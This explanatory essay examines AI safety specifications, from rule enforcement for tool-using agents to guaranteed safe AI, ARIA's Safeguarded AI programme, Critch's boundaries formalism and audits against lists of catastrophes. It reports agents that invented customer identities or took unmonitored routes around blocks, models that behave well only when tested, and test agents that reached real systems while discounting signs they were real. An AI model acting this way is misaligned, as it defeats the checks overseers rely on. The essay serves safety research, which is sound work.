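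Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, argues that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user wants. *Intent Formalization* (2026) likewise treats the user as the only authority, but it also reports that automated tests found gaps in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", which is a reason not to rely on people alone. Test data written by people is also limited, because reference outputs record only one interpretation of an ambiguous task (*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, 2026).

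*Generation Of A Complete Set Of Properties* (Goldberg, 2020) describes a way to use human judgement when checking a circuit against its specification. Software generates properties that the finished circuit has but its specification does not imply. The designer reviews each property and adds it to the specification if it is wanted. An unwanted property exposes a bug.

The program is the wrong standard for a safety audit for another reason. In the notation for coverage, *B* is the set of sequences a system can produce, *P* the set its property permits and *H* the set of harmful ones. SpecRL rewards specifications that leave little in *P* outside *B*, but a safety property can permit many sequences outside *B* as long as none of them are harmful. For example, no rule needs to forbid the agent from moving Bob's meeting to 4 pm when 3 pm is also free. An auditor should therefore draw the wrong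 behaviours from *H*, using a catalogue of harms that people have reviewed.

### Rules for other agents

Most agent safety tests do not state checkable rules. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for agents. They are largely the same group that wrote the calendar paper. They found that 61% of the sets gave the agent no requirements, and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, without defining "unsafe".

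They then examined rules for an airline assistant, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. For the medical one, an automated STPA tool produced 5,138 candidate requirements. To keep the study manageable, they took a random 4%, merged these into 77, drew 20 at random and split those into 38. Another 50 came directly from a language model. Sampling is reasonable for estimating what share of requirements software can enforce, but a hospital that derived its rules this way would leave most of its catalogue unexamined.

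Across the three agents, ordinary software could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Only five of the 93 needed information-flow or temporal rules, the two kinds in the calendar example. Simpler checks were enough for the rest, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. Software checks could not enforce requirements such as keeping a neutral tone, not inventing facts, or judging whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. An auditor has to list these as gaps in the enforced rules, even though they are written requirements.

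Without enforcement, OpenAI's GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable airline rule in 20% of tasks, even though its instructions contained the rules. With enforcement, it broke none, and the share of tasks completed rose from 68% to 70%. The lack of violations follows from the design, because the same rules both blocked violations and defined them, so it isn't evidence about harms that the rules omit.

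*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows how much the choice of catalogue matters. Zhang and Jiang tested a safety system that combines 46 logical rules with a language model on two lists of harms. It caught all 176 harmful scenarios on a list of mostly criminal requests. On a list of 27 attacks that trick an agent into harming whoever deployed it, the system stopped four, and the rules without the language model stopped one. The rules checked for things like dangerous system commands, while many of these attacks used ordinary tools for sending money or email. Zhang and Jiang then compared eight categories of harm to an agent's owner with four existing lists. None of those lists included leaks of sensitive business relationships, such as client lists or merger talks.

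A rule can also address the right harm but miss some of the ways an agent can cause it, as the calendar's privacy rule does by restricting only email. *ActPlane* (2026) generates a policy for each task and enforces it in the operating system. It stopped the agent in 78 of the 106 tasks where an unprotected agent did something unsafe. In the other 28, a matching rule existed, but the agent reached the same result by a path the software did not monitor.

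The number of rules needed depends on how varied the harms are. In *AIR* (2026), 25 rules were enough for 750 coding-agent tasks, but agents that operate a computer needed 25 rules for only 210 tasks. A different kind of risk usually required a new rule. Automatic translation can produce rules that are too strict. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, reports a rule that required confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so a customer would have had to give approval before the agent could look up a flight's status.

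Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and considered specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of plain-language planning tasks only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time when translating them into a formal language, though the lower figure is for GPT-4o, an old model. They also compared seven systems that verify or enforce agent rules, and found that none fully addressed credential protection or interactions among several agents.

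Their review includes a study of customer-service agents that seems to contradict Hong and colleagues. Software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they invented customer identities and tried other unsafe routes. The study used two fairly small open models, while Hong and colleagues used stronger ones and returned an error message identifying the rule the agent had broken. Either difference might explain the gap, and nobody has replicated the 5% figure.

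*ToolGuardian* (2026), another system that enforces rules on tool calls, warns that its rules are an executable policy, not proof that the policy is complete. It recommends planting faults in the rules and having independent people write test scenarios. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that standard test suites detected only 40% to 56% of the safety-relevant changes when experimenters loosened restrictions on which agent could use which tool. A suite that tried each forbidden combination of agent and tool detected all of these changes.

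## Proposed guarantees for advanced AI set against lists of catastrophes

The calendar agent had three tools, so its developers could write rules for specific losses. A more capable AI might advise a biologist, help run a power grid or write code that nobody reads. Dalrymple and colleagues want such systems to have a mathematical guarantee that they will not cause serious harm, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. An auditor would have to check the system's specification against catastrophes that have never happened.

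### World model, specification and verifier

The argument for guarantees starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's output. The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the AI, or one particular output, meets the specification. This evidence can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time increases.

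Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing the specification by how much safety each would bring if it worked:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Plain language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect |
| 3 | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states |
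| 5 | Parts written by AI, all of them audited by people |
| 6 | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties that are hard to formalise |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context |

Engineers already work at level 3 when they prove that a robot avoids collisions. Doing this for open-ended systems is much harder. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on what the listener does with it, so a rule against harmful advice needs a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Engineers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a capable system may find plans that score well on it but are still harmful.

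Learning the specification from human behaviour is also difficult, because several sets of preferences usually fit the data, no matter how much data there is. Another option is a deliberately strict rule, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two specifications give different results, much as philosophers do with definitions of harm.

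### The Safeguarded AI programme in late 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

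That goal has receded because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway.

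ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for AI that controls physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, working from the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA reports on its *Safeguarded AI* page that this hypothesis proved false. It also announces there that Nora Ammann has become programme director and Dalrymple a technical adviser.

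The programme now runs until the end of 2027 and has two parts. One is an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. The other applies these methods, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some theory projects as finished and others as active, and lists cybersecurity funding as open on a rolling basis. Ammann's examples of possible applications range from cryptographic libraries to vaccine supply chains, but none is a general-purpose assistant.

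Because AI agents will do most of the proving, the programme is also funding ways to help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### Respect for boundaries as a safety property

Dalrymple's hope for a comprehensive specification rested on the idea that safety might require much less than a full account of human values. *Safety First* explains that safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes don't occur, which may be easier to specify than everything people want. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes his "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" of December 2022. It holds that there is a set of measurable features of possible futures, all understandable to people, that could be kept near zero with available science, and that doing so would make it very likely that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe.

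Dalrymple looked to boundaries for the features themselves. He endorsed the account of this idea in *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* as his "current best hope". Andrew Critch had worked out the mathematics in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch's examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence and a national border. He defines a living system as a part of the world with an inside and a boundary that approximately separates the inside from everything else. The system acts through the active part of its boundary and perceives through the passive part. Its inside and boundary together make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

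At each time *t*, the state of the world splits into the inside *V*ₜ, the active boundary *A*ₜ, the passive boundary *P*ₜ and the environment *E*ₜ. Critch measures *infiltration* at each step by

*I*(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ),

and combines the steps, for example by taking the average or the maximum. Here *I*(*X* ; *Y* | *Z*) is the information, in bits, that *Y* gives about *X* to someone who already knows *Z*. Infiltration is zero when the environment affects a person's next state only through what the person perceives. A matching formula measures what leaks out of the inside without passing through the person's actions.

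Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether an odourless gas puts someone to sleep within one time step. The flip then gives one bit of information about the person's next state that their perceptions do not, so infiltration is one bit. If the flip instead determines which of two advertisements the person sees, it affects their eyes first and their mind a step later, so infiltration is zero, whatever the advertisement persuades them to do.

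The result depends on the length of a step and on what counts as the boundary. With shorter steps, and with the lining of the lungs included in the passive boundary, the gas also scores zero. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple (davidad) calls the formula's single global clock "clearly inadequate". Critch's definition has a second part that helps here. A system survives only while some decision rule, which maps its inside and boundary to its next inside state and action, still describes its behavior well. A dead person makes no decisions and so fails this condition however the boundary is drawn.

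Some boundary crossings are harmless. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open their boundaries to exchange DNA, each following its own decision rule, and neither violates the other. Dalrymple's example is a patient who consents to surgery. Without a way to represent consent, an overzealous AI might stop the surgeon. Dalrymple was keen for Critch to formalise such "boundary protocols" but did not see how to work out the mathematics himself.

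Infiltration is also not a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. It is calculated from the probabilities of many possible histories, so a single run has no identifiable step that violates it. Because an auditor needs a definite event, the audit below uses a wording that combines Critch's and Dalrymple's ideas, though neither of them wrote it: *the system never causes anything to get inside a protected person or group except through their perceptions or with their consent, and never ends their ability to make decisions*.

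### Three lists of catastrophes

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and civil society. The list is short because every entry creates work for the companies that sign. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so the code has something like an "other" row.

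For the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues (2024) instead searched for existing classifications of AI risk and copied out their entries. The first version held 777 risks from 43 documents, and the collection has since more than doubled. Many entries overlap, and the number of documents that mention a risk measures how much people write about it, not how likely it is.

More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper. Over 30 countries nominated advisers for the report. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and reviews the evidence for each risk. This reliance on evidence favours risks that researchers have already been able to study.

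The lists agree on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and differ most on the centralisation of power. The repository has a category for it, but the code does not name it among its four risks, and the international report gives it no section of its own. In the robotaxi case, two teams' hazard lists can be compared to estimate how many hazards both missed. The same method would underestimate the number of risks missing from all three lists here, because their writers drew on much the same literature.

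Governments have not settled which harms count either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, and the first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

### An audit of the boundary property

The audit applies the property to five scenarios. Critch, Dalrymple and the compilers of the lists did not choose these scenarios or supply the verdicts.

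| Scenario | Where it is listed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | All three | Forbidden, but the proof needs doubtful assumptions |
| Attack on infrastructure | All three | Not expressible unless organisations have boundaries |
| Mass manipulation | All three | Permitted |
| Seizure of power by a few people | MIT repository | Violence forbidden, takeover from inside permitted |
| Gradual loss of human influence | MIT repository and international report, in part | Permitted |

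**Engineered pandemic.** A pathogen enters people's bodies without their consent, so the property forbids an AI from causing a pandemic. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes Dalrymple's view that boundaries would protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which occurs inside the boundary.

The proof is difficult because the world model has to include what people do with the AI's answers, since an AI is more likely to contribute to a pandemic by helping a person than by releasing a virus itself. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing each person by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and having the verifier check all of them. The verifier will then reject almost all useful advice about viruses if the set includes someone who turns it into a weapon, but leaving that person out means assuming that nobody will try. An obstacle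 analysis, as in the landing case, would begin by negating that assumption.

A cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity kills people by stopping heating, hospitals and water pumps, without anything entering their bodies. If only individuals have boundaries, the property cannot describe the attack itself, although the deaths might count as ending people's ability to make decisions. Dalrymple agrees that boundaries are not enough for safety and that things such as clean water and clean air would probably need separate specifications.

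He also accepts that institutions and nations may have boundaries. If a power company has one, breaking into its control network violates the property. But an attacker with a stolen password enters through a channel the company opened on purpose, so the modeller has to decide whether a valid password amounts to consent. The same problem arose with Easterbrook's door lock in the care home.

**Mass manipulation.** The property has a gap here even if the world model is perfect. Persuasion reaches people through their eyes and ears, so an AI could send millions of voters false messages tailored to their fears without any infiltration. The voters would still make decisions, each responding to the messages as their decision rule predicts. Dalrymple aimed, among other things, to forbid disrespect for people's autonomy, but the formula doesn't distinguish deceiving people from informing them. Counting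 every strong influence on the mind as a violation would also forbid good teaching.

This gap also weakens the protection in other rows. An AI could persuade people to consent to something the property would otherwise forbid, such as an implant or a dangerous drug. The property allows each step, because the persuasion goes through people's perceptions and they consent to the rest.

**Seizure of power by a few people.** The property forbids an AI from shooting or imprisoning a president's opponents. It offers much less protection against a takeover in which AI systems already run the army's logistics, the tax office and the police, and a small group of officials quietly changes whose orders the systems follow. If the state is the protected group, these officials are already inside its boundary. Dalrymple's remark about cancer applies here too, since the damage comes from within. Giving every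 ministry and court its own boundary would catch some of these cases, but the modeller would need to know which transfers of authority are legitimate.

Dalrymple's most ambitious aim is to forbid excluding humans from cooperation, which would address this row more directly. He suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a world model and then treating them as players in a cooperative game. He added that he had not thought much about this direction.

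*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people gradually lose influence, without any attack or scheming AI. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and participation. If AI replaces these contributions, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, and people have less power to correct them. The choices that lead to this may each be sensible for whoever makes them. For example, a company automates a department because its competitors have, a government comes to rely on taxes from AI firms, and a citizen asks an AI how to vote.

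The property permits each of these steps. Nothing crosses anyone's boundary without consent, and people still make decisions, although those decisions have less and less effect. Critch's formulas measure the information that crosses a boundary, but not how much a person's actions change the world outside it.

The choice of baseline can also hide the total loss. Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Suppose engineers add a limit on lost influence that allows each new AI system to reduce people's share of important decisions by up to 1% compared with not deploying it. If 200 systems each use the full allowance, the share falls to 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of its original value, even though every system has passed. The clinic in the tuberculosis example went wrong similarly by comparing each new drug only with the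 last one. Engineers would have to fix the baseline at a particular year and add a variable for human influence to the world model, but there is no agreed way to measure that influence.

Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raises the same concern about her own programme, asking whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the means people use to keep them aligned with human interests. The programme treats this as a question for social scientists as well as mathematicians. It also funds research on how groups with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks.

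### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four such cases. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts agents breaking out of test environments among the incidents that have damaged trust in AI.

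Suppose the testers had wanted to prove that *the agent attacks only machines inside the test*, assuming that every machine it can reach is inside the test. The proof takes one line and works for any agent, because the agent can't reach anything else to attack. Safety then depends entirely on the network settings, so this row is the same kind of gap as the tank's stuck sensor.

The boundary property would not have helped. A world model of a simulated network contains no real companies, and so no boundaries to violate.

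Engineers could instead try to prove that the test network, a much smaller system than the agent, has no route to the internet. They could also monitor each run for signs that the world model is wrong. Ammann's plans include this kind of monitoring. The monitoring should not depend on the AI model under test, because Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

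### The dispute over formal guarantees

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much for AI. One of his objections is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact would simplify the task but make the conclusions irrelevant.

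The guaranteed safe AI proposal partly avoids this objection, because the verifier can check an output, such as a program with an accompanying proof, without examining or understanding the network that produced it. This works well for code or a schedule of power-station output, but badly for a conversation, where the harm depends on the person listening.

A second dispute is over a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, that DNA synthesis machines should require proof that what they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He points out that biologists don't know what all human DNA does, and that a full proof would also involve quantum chemistry.

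Dalrymple and colleagues include an easier task, a machine that provably cannot synthesise *certain* pathogens. Engineers could prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a list, but this property would permit a new, unlisted pathogen. The paper's more ambitious example is an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. This covers more of the pandemic row but is much more open to Hatfield-Dodds's objection.

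A check between these two extremes would reject any sequence that might code for a protein able to get a virus into human cells. It would not have to simulate a whole body or predict how ill anyone would become. But it would reject some useful gene therapies, miss toxins that need no virus, and still rely on accurate predictions of how proteins bind.

Critics also object to guarantees about the physical world in general. Even perfect equations need initial conditions, and nobody can measure the present state of a human body, let alone a society, in enough detail to calculate what happens next.

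The standard reply is that a model has to be right but need not be exact, like the storage tank's allowance for sensor error. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to overestimate the range of possible effects. But a wide range can rule out everything useful, as the worst-case following distance did for cars. For an AI that talks to people, a range wide enough to be safe may rule out nearly every sentence.

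They also offer a formula for an imperfect model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. So a guarantee over a short period is far easier to support than one over the years that gradual disempowerment takes. Someone also has to justify the value of ε. In the 2026 tests, the model of the surroundings was wrong from the first step.

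A bolder argument in the paper is that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if they can predict the world well enough to do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might choose. An AI's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that people cannot audit.

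The paper's remaining reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps an auditor, although a written list of assumptions does not reveal a variable that nobody thought to include. The audit above also bears on Hatfield-Dodds's preference for asking directly what could go wrong. The list of catastrophes gave a reason to check whether the boundary property permits manipulation, but the property had to be precise before anyone could see that it does.

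Some critics also doubted that AI would make formal methods less laborious soon enough to matter. Progress since 2024 has resolved much of this doubt for proofs about software. It has helped less with the other requirements, such as data about human bodies or a measure of political influence, because better theorem proving does not supply them.

### Guarantees in narrow domains

The case for guarantees is strongest where engineers can describe the whole system. In its HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA had teams build software from formally verified components. Ammann reports that the components withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. The result concerned hacking, and nobody had proved that the helicopter could not crash.

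In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating ARIA's tools was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Operators of these systems now use the internet to send data that used to travel along dedicated wires. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that a London start-up has raised $2.2 million from private investors for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

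Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of general AI. He argues that machine learning will still outperform handwritten programs at many tasks, so companies will keep using it. He also does not expect AI to remain a mere tool, because a user can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action to take next, feeds the answer to a robot and repeats.

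Under his argument, narrow guarantees are limited but still useful. A verified firewall would block some attacks on infrastructure, whether by a person or an AI, and its proof would not require a theory of human psychology. But the firewall would not stop an employee from letting the attacker in if an AI had persuaded them to.
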